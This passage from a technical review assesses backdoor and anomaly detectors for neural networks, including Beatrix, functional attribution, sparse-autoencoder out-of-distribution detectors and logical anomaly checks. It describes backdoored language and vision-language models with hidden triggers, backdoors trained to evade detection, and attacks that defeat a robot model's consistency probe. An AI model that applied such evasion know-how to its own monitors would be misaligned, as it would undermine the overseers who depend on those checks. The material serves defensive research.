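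| Detector | GTSRB, same trigger | GTSRB, varying trigger | CIFAR-10, same trigger | CIFAR-10, varying trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 91.9% | 29.7% | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SentiNet | 93.8% | 0% | 93.5% | 0% |
| SCAn | 91.4% | 75.3% | 93.5% | 33.0% |
| Beatrix | 98.1% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

On CIFAR-10 with varying triggers, Beatrix had a recall of 99.0% and a precision of 95.4%, which means it flagged about 4.8% of normal images. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber real detections if attacks were rare. On GTSRB, it flagged only about 0.2% of normal images.

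Ma and colleagues emphasize F1 scores of 91.1% for Beatrix and 36.9% for SCAn, the previous best method, but these scores are for a different task, finding which classes an attacker has targeted. For this task, Beatrix collects many images that received the same label and tests whether their activations form two distinct groups. In 43 backdoored traffic sign models, each with one target class, Beatrix found 41 of the targets and wrongly flagged 6 other classes. SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged 41. Another method, MNTD, had an F1 score of 69.4%, but it only determines whether a model has a backdoor.

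Beatrix needed little normal data. It used 30 images per class in the main tests and could still identify the target class with 8. It also remained effective when up to 5 of the 30 images contained triggers. Beatrix worked on several other kinds of trigger too. It detected 99.99% of images with added reflections at a false positive rate of 5%, and 89.9% of images with a nearly invisible warp. It did worse on text and speech. At the same false positive rate, it detected 75.2% of texts in which the trigger was a generated sentence and 77.5% of speech recordings in which it was a burst of noise.

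When Ma and colleagues replaced the robust statistics, the median and MAD, with the mean and variance, the F1 score for individual images fell from 97.2% to 86.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 96.6% on GTSRB. They didn't run Beatrix with only the diagonal entries of each Gram matrix, which describe channels one at a time, so we can't tell how much of its performance comes from unusual combinations of channels and how much from single channels that are unusually active.

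### An attacker who trains against Beatrix

In the adaptive test, the attacker had full knowledge of Beatrix and controlled the model's training. The attacker trained the model to make the Gram matrices of triggered images resemble those of normal images from the target class. A higher evasion weight in the table means the training put more emphasis on this goal.

| Images | Evasion weight | Accuracy on normal images | Trigger success | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
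|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.05 | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| GTSRB | 0.5 | 93.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB | 1 | 79.7% | 89.1% | 92.4% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

At the highest weight, the attack defeated Beatrix on CIFAR-10 but also badly damaged the model. Ma and colleagues stress that it succeeded only with such damage, but the result at the middle weight is more worrying. Nearly half of the triggered images escaped detection at a false positive rate of 1%, and the model's accuracy on normal images was 89.8%, about 4 percentage points below that of the ordinary backdoored model. A buyer who didn't know what accuracy to expect might accept such a model. Beatrix detected the attack much better on traffic signs, perhaps because signs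 of the same class look more alike and so have narrower normal ranges.

Backdoors trained to keep activations looking normal weaken activation-based detection in general.

### Comparing how losses move

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model reached by an unusual internal process, even if they look plausible. Instead of comparing activations, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether the output for a new input depends on the model's weights in the same way as the outputs for trusted inputs do.

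The method makes a long series of small changes to the weights, staying close to the original model. After each change, it measures the loss on every input. The loss is −log p(ŷ), where ŷ is the label that the original model predicted, so it rises as the altered model becomes less confident in that label. No correct labels are necessary. If two images depend on the same features, such as a wing, a change that damages those features should raise the loss on both. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs:

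S(x) = average over trusted z of Corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(z))

Here ℓ(x) is the list of losses for input x across all the weight changes. A low score raises an alarm. The table shows an invented case with one trusted image and four weight changes.

| Image labeled "airplane" | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
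| Normal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| With trigger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The normal airplane image has larger losses than the trusted one, but the two images' losses rise and fall together. The losses on the triggered image follow a different pattern, even though all three images have the same label.

Keenan and colleagues explain this pattern by the attacker's need to preserve accuracy on normal inputs. A backdoor should therefore rely mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal predictions. They checked this in a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyze completely. They ranked directions of weight change by how sharply each affected the loss on trusted images. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the effect of weight changes on normal images, while it took 1,605 to account for the same share on triggered images. The mathematical argument relies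 on assumptions that large networks don't strictly satisfy, so it explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Results on image and language models

For images, Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attacks and data sets from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They measured performance with a rating that rises when attacks succeed less often and falls when the model loses accuracy on normal images. A perfect defense scores 1 and one that changes nothing scores 0.5.

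The best version for judging one image at a time, which also takes the size of the losses into account, averaged 0.928. STRIP, the best of the seven other defenses, averaged 0.833. This version had a higher average than all seven on each of the four data sets, but on CIFAR-10 it only narrowly beat a method that repairs the model, 0.938 to 0.931. When all test images were available together, a version that grouped them by their losses reached 0.972.

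Two other versions did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, scoring only 0.5 against one attack, which is no better than having no defense. The ratings used the best threshold for each detector, which a defender without examples of the attack couldn't choose. The seven defenses didn't include Beatrix or TED++, so the study doesn't show whether functional attribution outperforms them.

Keenan and colleagues also trained language models to give a fixed hostile reply to certain prompts. In the simple case, the trigger was a special tag in the prompt. In the harder case, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was that the user worked as a software engineer. The table shows AUCs for functional attribution and for the best of four detectors that use activations.

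| Trigger | Model | Functional attribution | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tag | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Special tag | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0.982 | 0.761 |

The method also reached 1.000 on a backdoor trained to evade an activation-based detector, but Keenan and colleagues did not test one trained to evade functional attribution itself.

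Part of the advantage may come from the reply, because the method measures the loss on the words the model generates and every triggered reply was the same short phrase. Another experiment reduces this problem by using only "True" or "False" as answers. A language model judged whether sums were correct, using normal arithmetic for a character called Alice and a deliberately wrong rule for one called Bob. With only Alice's questions as trusted inputs, the version that groups test inputs separated her questions from Bob's perfectly. The characters' names still differed, so the losses might reflect the prompt as well as the rule.

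The same approach can detect adversarial perturbations. On a ResNet-18 without a backdoor, the grouping version had an AUC of 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack, though only 0.880 for the one-step FGSM attack.

The main drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt with the smaller language model and 26 seconds with the larger one, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds with the smaller one. For images it took 0.12 seconds, or about 0.015 with fewer weight changes, while Beatrix took 35 millionths of a second per image in its own tests. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a fast activation-based detector, with a threshold low enough to catch most attacks, and then applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags.

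### When the trigger is an ordinary object

The software engineer example is hard to detect because nothing in the prompt is unusual. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, created the same problem for models that describe images. Their attacker has access to the training data and process but doesn't alter the photographs. In one attack, the model adds a phrase the attacker chose to its caption whenever a photograph clearly shows a certain object, such as a dog.

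This attack succeeded on 95.8% to 100% of the relevant photographs from three collections when tested on LLaVA, a widely used open vision-language model. Rebuilding each image with an autoencoder to remove hidden patterns disabled the competing attacks, which depended on changes to the pixels. It did little against the concept trigger, because the rebuilt image still showed the triggering concept, such as a dog.

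A check on the photograph alone would find no foreign part, because only the model's response to the dog is abnormal. The dog has its usual parts in their usual places, and it may be standing in an ordinary park. The anomaly score A(x) would be low for the label "dog", and a check against a co-occurrence graph would not flag the scene.

Comparing the output with the image can still help when the two disagree. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on a CIFAR-10 model that an attacker had trained to output "bird" whenever an image combined an airplane and an automobile. Beatrix detected 92.1% of these images at a false positive rate of 5%, with an AUC of 0.969. Both objects are ordinary, but their features don't fit the label "bird", and the mixture is unusual. Neither sign is present when an image shows a single dog and the caption is otherwise correct. Beatrix also requires statistics from normal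 inputs for each class, and a model that writes free text has no fixed set of classes.

Shen and colleagues also designed an attack that makes a model describe cats as other animals, usually without any visible sign in the photograph. The attack suppressed the correct word in 98.9% of cases on COCO, but in only 34.1% on the smaller Flickr8k. A separate model without the backdoor could expose this error by detecting a cat, much as UnMask's part detector exposes a bicycle labeled "bird". This check would be less useful if the attack instead inserted a plausible opinion or recommendation that the photograph could not support or contradict.

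Both attacks also made the models' captions somewhat worse. On COCO, the phrase attack lowered LLaVA's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human-written captions, from 137.8 to 118.0. A defender who knew the original score could take the drop as a warning, but couldn't identify the trigger from it.

Functional attribution is more promising because it compares how the model responds to different inputs. But an ordinary trigger makes trusted inputs harder to collect. Any large set of everyday photographs is likely to include dogs, which would also activate the backdoor. When Keenan and colleagues tested an ordinary image trigger, placing it in 5% of the trusted images lowered one version's AUC from 0.997 to 0.878. A defender who noticed the odd captions could remove those photographs, but the method might then flag dogs even in a model without a backdoor, because the trusted set would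 contain none.

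## Can a check tell natural change from an attack?

Other structural checks, like functional attribution, might flag a harmless dog. They measure how far an input departs from normal data, and an input can depart from it for many innocent reasons. Whether such an input should raise an alarm depends on what has changed and on what the system is for.

Semantic shift occurs when a photograph shows something for which the classifier has no label. A classifier with labels only for birds and bicycles will mislabel a kangaroo, so an alarm is nearly always useful. In covariate shift, the classifier has a label for the object, but the object looks different, for instance because of fog, dusk or a new camera. The classifier may well still label it correctly, so an alarm helps only if the change has made the classifier unreliable.

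Familiar parts can also appear in a new but valid combination. Cormorants have both hooked beaks and webbed feet, and a detector trained on other birds might flag one even though the label "bird" is correct. In a wildlife identification app, this would be a false alarm. On a production line, a new combination is usually a fault. A bottle of orange juice with a cherry on its label has only familiar parts, but it is faulty because the manufacturer has decided which parts belong together.

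Whether a check needs to tell natural change from an attack also depends on how people or systems respond to its alarms. A self-driving car can slow down whenever it can't make sense of a scene, whatever the cause. A team that investigates attacks needs to know the cause, because otherwise it will get too many false alarms from natural changes such as fog.

### A normal range for every pair of features

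The main idea of the backdoor detector Beatrix comes from a detector for natural change. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) learned a normal range for every entry of a classifier's Gram matrices, which measure how strongly pairs of features are active at the same places. The range for a class runs from the lowest to the highest value among the training images that the network assigned to that class. Beatrix instead uses a range around the median.

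Values outside the range for the predicted class add to the score in the same way as in Beatrix. Sastry and Oore used every layer of the network and powers of the activations from 1 to 10. Because some layers have much larger sums than others, the detector divides each layer's sum δₗ(x) by the average sum for held-out normal images. The total deviation is

Δ(x) = Σₗ δₗ(x) / (average normal δₗ)

Suppose the sums for normal images average 2 in an early layer and 50 in a late one, and a new image has sums of 10 and 60. The plain total is 70, compared with a normal 52, which looks unremarkable. Dividing each sum by its layer's normal average before adding gives 5 + 1.2 = 6.2, compared with a normal 2, so the large excess in the early layer stands out.

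The method needs no examples of unfamiliar images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images it detected with ResNet classifiers at a false positive rate of 5%. The confidence check flags an image when the classifier's confidence is low.

| Classifier's training images | Unfamiliar images | Confidence check | Gram matrices | AUC of Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 49.8% | 99.6% | 0.999 |
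| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.5% | 97.6% | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | – | 32.8% | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-100 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 18.8% | 96.6% | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3% | 80.8% | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | – | 12.1% | 0.678 |

The detector caught most images of scenes and house numbers, which look very different from the CIFAR images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of photographs but different classes. When one was the familiar data and the other the unfamiliar data, the detector missed at least two thirds of the unfamiliar images. It therefore detects most "far" shifts but misses most "near" ones, where a new object resembles the known ones.

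Early layers provided the most useful evidence in every combination Sastry and Oore tested. This suggests that the detector responded largely to texture and fine detail rather than to unusual combinations of parts.

They also ran a test that the work on Beatrix lacks, using only the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices, which describe one channel at a time. When the detector measured distance from the extremes, average detection on far data was 95.4% with these entries, 95.6% with only the entries for pairs of channels, and 95.7% with both. In this version, which was the best, unusual activity in single channels was therefore enough to detect nearly all the images that the detector caught. Pairs made more difference when the detector measured distance from the average, with 90.1% for pairs and 86.6% for single channels.

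### Comparing sparse features with the class average

Two detectors from 2026 use the features of a top-k sparse autoencoder instead of raw channels. This type of autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each image and learns to rebuild the activations from them with minimal squared error.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their detector SAID. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of four layers of a ViT-B/16 that classifies ImageNet photographs. Each has 2,048 features, of which 128 can be active at once in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. For every class c and layer l, SAID stores the average feature list μ(c, l) over the training images. If zₗ is a new image's feature list at layer l and ŷ is its predicted class, the score is the average cosine similarity:

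S(x) = average over layers of [zₗ · μ(ŷ, l)] / [‖zₗ‖ ‖μ(ŷ, l)‖]

A low score raises an alarm.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, used only the class token, with 7,680 features and 128 active at once. Their detector looks at the features that are strongest on average for the predicted class, about 15% of the total. It rescales their values to sum to 1, both for the class average and for the new image. If Q is the resulting profile of the class and P is that of the image, the score is

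D(x) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

This is 0 when the profiles have the same shape and grows as their shapes diverge. The table compares the two formulas on an invented class with three typical features and one foreign one.

| Input labeled "bird" | Beak | Feathers | Claws | Wheel | Cosine similarity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the class average | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Every feature half as strong | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
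| Features evenly strong | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Complete bird with a wheel | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |

Neither formula's result changes when all features weaken in proportion. Adding the wheel lowers the cosine similarity but leaves the divergence at 0, because the second formula includes only bird features. In a real autoencoder, a strong foreign feature could affect the divergence by pushing a bird feature out of the top 128. Cosine similarity is still the safer choice for detecting parts that don't belong.

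### How well sparse features detect new classes

Both studies tested a ViT-B/16 on the same five image datasets of objects and textures outside ImageNet's classes. The table shows the share detected at a false positive rate of 5%, with the AUC in parentheses. SSB-Hard and NINCO are the near shifts.

| Unfamiliar images | SAID | Profile divergence |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 16.2% (0.726) | 17.6% (0.722) |
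| NINCO | 52.2% (0.873) | 51.9% (0.857) |
| iNaturalist | 84.8% (0.964) | 82.2% (0.952) |
| Textures | 79.8% (0.953) | 69.6% (0.911) |
| OpenImage-O | 73.1% (0.929) | 74.0% (0.921) |

Near shifts remain difficult to detect, and both detectors missed more than four fifths of the images in SSB-Hard. The gains over older methods, many of which measure distances between ordinary activations, are modest. SAID's average AUC over eight collections was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With ResNet-50 it led by only 0.896 to 0.893, and on SSB-Hard it trailed the best method by 0.643 to 0.725. Oh and colleagues detected an average of 59.0% of unfamiliar images, compared with 56.6% for the best alternative, which had a slightly higher AUC.

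SAID also had the best average results on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. These tests used ImageNet photographs with added corruptions, images taken under different camera and lighting conditions, and drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. But the benchmark counts every alarm on such an image as a success, even if the classifier labeled the image correctly, so a high score doesn't show that the alarms would be useful.

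The layer with the strongest mismatch might help identify the cause. Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar textures were easier to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO's new classes stood out most in the last layer. Drawings of familiar objects did too, so this clue is imperfect. SAID averages the layers, so its final score doesn't show which one had the strongest mismatch.

### What the explanations show

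Karmacharya and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, to name each sparse feature based on the 25 training images that activated it most. They then used the model to judge whether the names of an image's strongest features fitted the image. The names fitted normal images more often than shifted ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. The researchers instructed the model to reject a name only if it clearly didn't apply, so the judgments were lenient for both groups.

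An operator can infer from a poor fit that the network has registered something the photograph doesn't show, but can't infer the reason. Natural change can have this effect, but so can an attack, as with the bird-head unit in VGG-16.

Oh and colleagues, who did not name their features, found that an unfamiliar object activates the main features of the class the network assigns to it, though less strongly and more evenly than a real member does. For example, nature photographs that the network labeled "plant pot" activated many plant-pot features but hardly any rosehip features. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, attacked images also moved toward their false class without becoming typical of it. A detector that relies on this partial resemblance could respond to both new objects and attacks without distinguishing between them.

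### A new object made of known features

A combination of existing features may be enough to identify an unfamiliar object. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on nine of the ten classes in Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They left out the tench, the fish that BagNet often recognized by the fingers holding it. They then searched for a combination of features that could identify tench, counting an image as a tench only if every chosen feature was active.

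When the training data contained no tench, the best combination of features from a top-k autoencoder identified tench with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single feature when tench were included. For autoencoders with no fixed limit on active features, leaving out tench lowered the best score from 0.87 to 0.74. The combination that scored 0.74 found only 61% of the tench, although 94% of the images it picked out were tench.

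Zhang, Lin and colleagues used labeled photographs of tench to choose the features, so this did not test unaided detection. Tench were also the easiest class to separate in the activations of DINOv3, the network that supplied the autoencoders' input. Still, the result means a new object can look like a mix of known features, and a check that searches only for foreign features would miss it. A check that learns which features normally occur together might catch the tench, but it might flag a cormorant for the same reason.

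Rejecting unfamiliar inputs more strictly can also make it harder to recognize familiar ones. When choosing features in another experiment on Imagenette, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave more weight to excluding artificial unfamiliar inputs. Error on familiar images rose from 0.019 to 0.049 for top-k autoencoders and from 0.041 to 0.066 for the other kind.

### Normal components in a faulty product

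In industrial inspection, a rule can determine which new combinations are faults. A product has a logical anomaly when its components all look normal but their number, position or combination breaks a rule. A scratch or dent is a structural anomaly. *LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026) describes MVTec LOCO, which Bergmann and colleagues released in 2022, as the first dataset for detecting logical anomalies. It has 3,644 images in five categories, and its training images are all normal. In one category, each of 15 compartments must hold exactly one pushpin.

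A list of parts isn't enough to check such rules. *SGDB* (2026) describes two bags with the same number of screws, only one of which meets the rules on measurements, and a tray with the right utensils in the wrong order. *TMUAD* (2025) describes a detector that failed to flag two pins in one compartment when the total number of pins was correct.

LogiCo tracks the identity and position of each component. It uses DINOv3 to compare each image patch with the names of the expected components, such as "peach" and "orange", and assigns the best match. It then replaces each patch's activations with the average for all patches of the same component, which removes fine detail but preserves the layout.

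During training, LogiCo deletes, replaces, duplicates or partly erases components in this simplified map, and a network learns to restore the activations of the original, normal image. Given a new image, the network rebuilds its activations. A large difference between the rebuilt and actual activations at some position suggests that the component there doesn't fit the rest.

Counts are hard to learn this way, so another network checks the component map directly for missing or extra pieces, and a third checks for structural damage. LogiCo standardizes the three results using their averages and standard deviations on normal images, then takes the highest value anywhere in the image as the image's anomaly score.

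In one comparison on MVTec LOCO, LogiCo had an AUC of 0.963, SALAD, which models the normal distribution of component maps, had 0.932, and PatchCore, which models only local patches, had 0.756. However, *SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) reported 0.961 for its method, so LogiCo's lead may be very small.

These results show that a check based on the arrangement of parts can work when the product and the camera position are nearly fixed. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested what happens when the conditions change. They left some test images unaltered and made others darker or zoomed out, at one of three strengths. None of these changes affected whether the product was correct.

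| Detector | AUC for logical anomalies, original images | AUC with mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.623 |
| Classifier trained on edited images | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Same classifier, no brightness or zoom changes in training | 0.932 | 0.925 |

SALAD and CSAD, which also compares components with those in normal images, lost most of their advantage over chance on altered images. Many normal products in these images received higher anomaly scores than a typical faulty product in an unaltered image. Efe and Temizel attribute this to scores that depend on distance from normal data, which shows only one kind of lighting and one camera position.

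Their alternative trains a classifier on examples that break the rules. A person describes the correct product, a language model proposes 20 kinds of fault, and an image editor adds them to normal photographs. After a review removes failed edits, the classifier learns to separate normal products from faulty ones. Each edited photograph has nearly the same lighting and camera position as its original, so the classifier can't use those conditions to tell them apart.

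Efe and Temizel also grouped the normal training images automatically and gave each group its own class, because a classifier with one class for all normal juice bottles might accept any familiar juice with any familiar fruit icon. The juice bottle groups matched the three kinds of fruit, except that banana juice was split into two groups. The method was slightly less accurate than CSAD and SALAD on the original images, and the only changes tested were simulated ones in brightness and distance. It also requires someone to describe the correct product, which is much easier for a box of pushpins than for a street.

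### Comparing patterns of change

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed DNN-GP to diagnose attacks and natural changes with the same set of concepts. They trained it separately from the classifier, so it uses neither the classifier's activations nor its predicted label. An encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, 8 × 8 for CIFAR-10. DNN-GP replaces each vector with the closest of 512 learned prototypes, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. These prototypes are the concepts, though they have no names. For every position in the grid, DNN-GP records the chosen concept and its distance from the original vector.

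The diagnosis compares an altered image with its original to find where the concepts changed. The table shows how often each alteration replaced the concept at a given position on CIFAR-10, from the least affected position to the most. The limits are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Change to the image | Share of images with a new concept at a position |
|---|---|
| FGSM, limit of 32 | 64–72% |
| PGD, limit of 32 | 60–69% |
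| Carlini–Wagner attack | 4–11% |
| DeepFool, another attack that seeks a small change | 1–4% |
| Color shift | 90–93% |

The color shift changed concepts almost everywhere, while the attacks with small perturbations changed few, mostly near the center. Wang and colleagues treat the color shift as an attack, but they drew similar conclusions about natural corruption. The extent of the change is therefore a possible clue to its cause, but an unreliable one, because strong attacks also changed most of the grid and a mild natural change might affect little of it. Measuring the change also requires the unaltered image, which a system in use normally doesn't have.

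For detection, DNN-GP combines the concepts and distances and uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.8% to 100% of attacks across six types, with a false positive rate of 4%. It also caught 100% of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as noise, blur or altered brightness, with a false positive rate below 5%.

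This detector only classifies an image as normal or abnormal, so it gives the same alarm for an attack and for blur. Wang and colleagues did not report how often their diagnosis correctly identifies the cause for a single image. They also acknowledge that they have not fully explained which patterns make detection so accurate. For example, the average distances for images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack overlapped with those for normal images, yet the detector caught every altered image.

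### How many alarms are attacks?

If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged input is an attack is

P(attack | alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

On its easiest set of classes, UnMask detected 96.75% of attacks and flagged 9.66% of normal photographs. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, the probability is

(0.001 × 0.9675) / (0.001 × 0.9675 + 0.999 × 0.0966) ≈ 0.0099

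Out of 100,000 inputs, UnMask would flag about 97 attacks and 9,650 normal photographs, so only about 1% of its alarms would be attacks. For half the alarms to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a hundredth of its actual value.

Natural change makes this worse. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 photographs are foggy, and a detector flags all of them along with every attack. DNN-GP similarly flagged both attacks and corrupted images.

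| Photographs | Number | Alarms at a 4% false positive rate on ordinary photographs | Alarms with no false positives on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Foggy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary | 97,900 | 3,916 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are attacks | – | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Even a detector that never flagged an ordinary photograph would produce twenty weather alarms for every attack. A second detector would help little if fog triggered both. Checking the timing of alarms might help more, since fog affects every photograph from a camera for hours, while an attack may affect only one. But an attacker who knew about this check could wait for fog before altering a photograph.

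## Can a check withstand an attacker who knows about it?

An attacker can wait for fog without having any access to the network. One with access could instead make the parts appear to support the false label. Freitas and colleagues argued that this should be much harder than changing the label alone, because the attacker must also change every part that contradicts the label. Whether they are right depends on how the network's signals for the label are related to its signals for the parts.

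### What does it cost to change the parts as well?

The argument's limits are easiest to see in a toy model where every score changes in proportion to the change in the image. Let the unit vector u₀ be the direction in which the false label's score rises fastest, and let unit vectors u₁ to uₖ be the corresponding directions for the scores of k parts. A change δ to the image moves score i by uᵢ · δ, and the attacker must move all k + 1 scores by one unit.

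Changing only the label takes a change of length 1, along u₀. If all the directions are perpendicular, moving along one has no effect on the other scores, so the attacker has to add them all up:

δ = u₀ + u₁ + … + uₖ

By Pythagoras' theorem, this change has length √(k + 1). With nine parts, that is √10, or about 3.2 times the length needed to change the label alone. But if all the scores share one direction, the change that moves the label also moves every part, so passing the check requires no additional change.

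Real networks probably lie somewhere in between. If every pair of directions has the same cosine similarity ρ, the smallest change is a multiple of the sum above, and its length is

√[(k + 1) / (1 + kρ)]

| Similarity between directions | Length with 3 parts | Length with 9 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one shared direction) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.29 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 2 | 3.16 |
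| −0.1 | 2.39 | 10 |

With a similarity of 0.5, checking nine parts makes the attack only 35% harder. The bird-head unit in VGG-16 suggests that similarities can be positive in practice, since it responded in line with the false label "bird" even though the attacker had not targeted the unit.

The linear model's formula holds at best for small changes to the image, because directions in a real network change as the image changes. The model also doesn't account for some parts being harder to move than others, or for the attacker needing to move only enough parts to avoid an alarm.

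The length of a change is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack is when the limit applies to each pixel. If every score depended on its own region of the image, an attacker could change all the regions at once without changing any pixel by more than the hardest score requires. On the other hand, the model assumes that the attacker can find the smallest change, which may be difficult if the check provides no useful gradients.

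Most importantly, the initial perturbation is often tiny, and if people can't see it, they may not see one 3.2 times as large either.

### Ten early detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set the pattern for testing detectors against informed attackers. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to examine ten detectors from seven papers, and considered attackers with zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows how the defender trained the detector but does not have the trained detector itself.

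None of the ten withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner measured the average length of the change an attack needed, which allows a rough comparison with the toy model. The last column shows how many perpendicular parts would increase that length by the same factor.

| What the detector uses | Images | Length without detector | Length with detector | Equivalent number of parts |
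|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 0.2 |
| A second network connected to inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 0.8 |
| How typical the activations are for the predicted class | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 2.5 |
| How much the output varies when units are switched off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 2.2 |

Random switching worked best on CIFAR-10, where it raised the required length about fivefold, the equivalent of 24 parts, but people still could not see the resulting changes.

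The detector based on typical activations is the closest of these to a structural check, because it compares an image with normal images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against the zero-knowledge attacker. 80% of the attacked images looked more typical of their false class than the originals did of their true class. A similar measure by Dong and colleagues had an AUC above 0.8 on ImageNet, so good results with one attack and data set may not carry over to others.

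A detector's accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack, even when the attack isn't designed to evade the detector. The detector connected to inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images.

Another detector depended on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. The border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, and typical attacks made them slightly brighter. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference between normal and attacked images disappeared on that dataset. A structural check tested only on centered objects or a fixed camera view could depend on a similar quirk.

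Keeping the detector secret helped little. When the attacker trained a copy of the extra-class detector on different data, attacks made for the copy fooled the real one 98% of the time. These attacks needed changes only 4% larger than attacks on an unprotected network under the same conditions.

Structural checks have had similar trouble with attackers who know about them, although Beatrix held up better than SCEME, the capsule detector or AmI. The tests of SCEME and the capsule detector set a limit in advance on how much the attacker could change the input. They therefore show that attackers could often evade the check within that limit, but not how much extra change this required.

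### When both signals come from the same image

A consistency check is weakest when an attack shifts both of the signals it compares. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) examines this problem in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a short plan, then produces the robot's movements. A probe scores how well the plan fits the instruction, mainly by checking whether both name the same object. The score also depends on the direction of movement, the state of the gripper and whether the plan is well formed.

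When an attacker replaced the object in the plan with a random one, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. When the attacker also took the probe into account, the AUC fell to 0.493, even though the attack disrupted the task just as much. In a live test, the probe flagged 5.5% of these attacks and 6.3% of normal runs.

Attacks on the camera image evaded the probe even though they did not take the probe into account. The AUC was between 0.551 and 0.692 at five strengths of FGSM, and 0.463 under strong random noise. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the model producing both the plan and the movements from the same representation of the image. A perturbation shifts the two together, so they still seem consistent. The probe's average score, 0.867 on normal images, changed by no more than 0.022.

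Some of their other evidence fits this explanation. Under FGSM, the movement tended to change more when the plan differed more from the original, with a correlation of 0.44. However, the probe compares the plan with the instruction, not with the movement. In some runs, the plan may have named the right object while the movement went wrong, and the probe would miss that error too.

### Separate networks and separate sensors

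UnMask uses a second network to find parts, which avoids a shared representation, but the two networks may have the same weaknesses. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed for convolutional object detectors on ViT classifiers, which have a very different structure. The patches fooled these classifiers at rates from 40.04% to 99.97%, depending on the model, including 65.17% for a recent DINOv3 model.

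These figures may overstate how much weakness the networks share. The study didn't compare the patches with random or ordinary ones, so part of the effect could come from covering the object. The same patch can also cause different mistakes in two networks. If it makes the classifier output "bird" and the part detector detect a door, UnMask should still raise an alarm.

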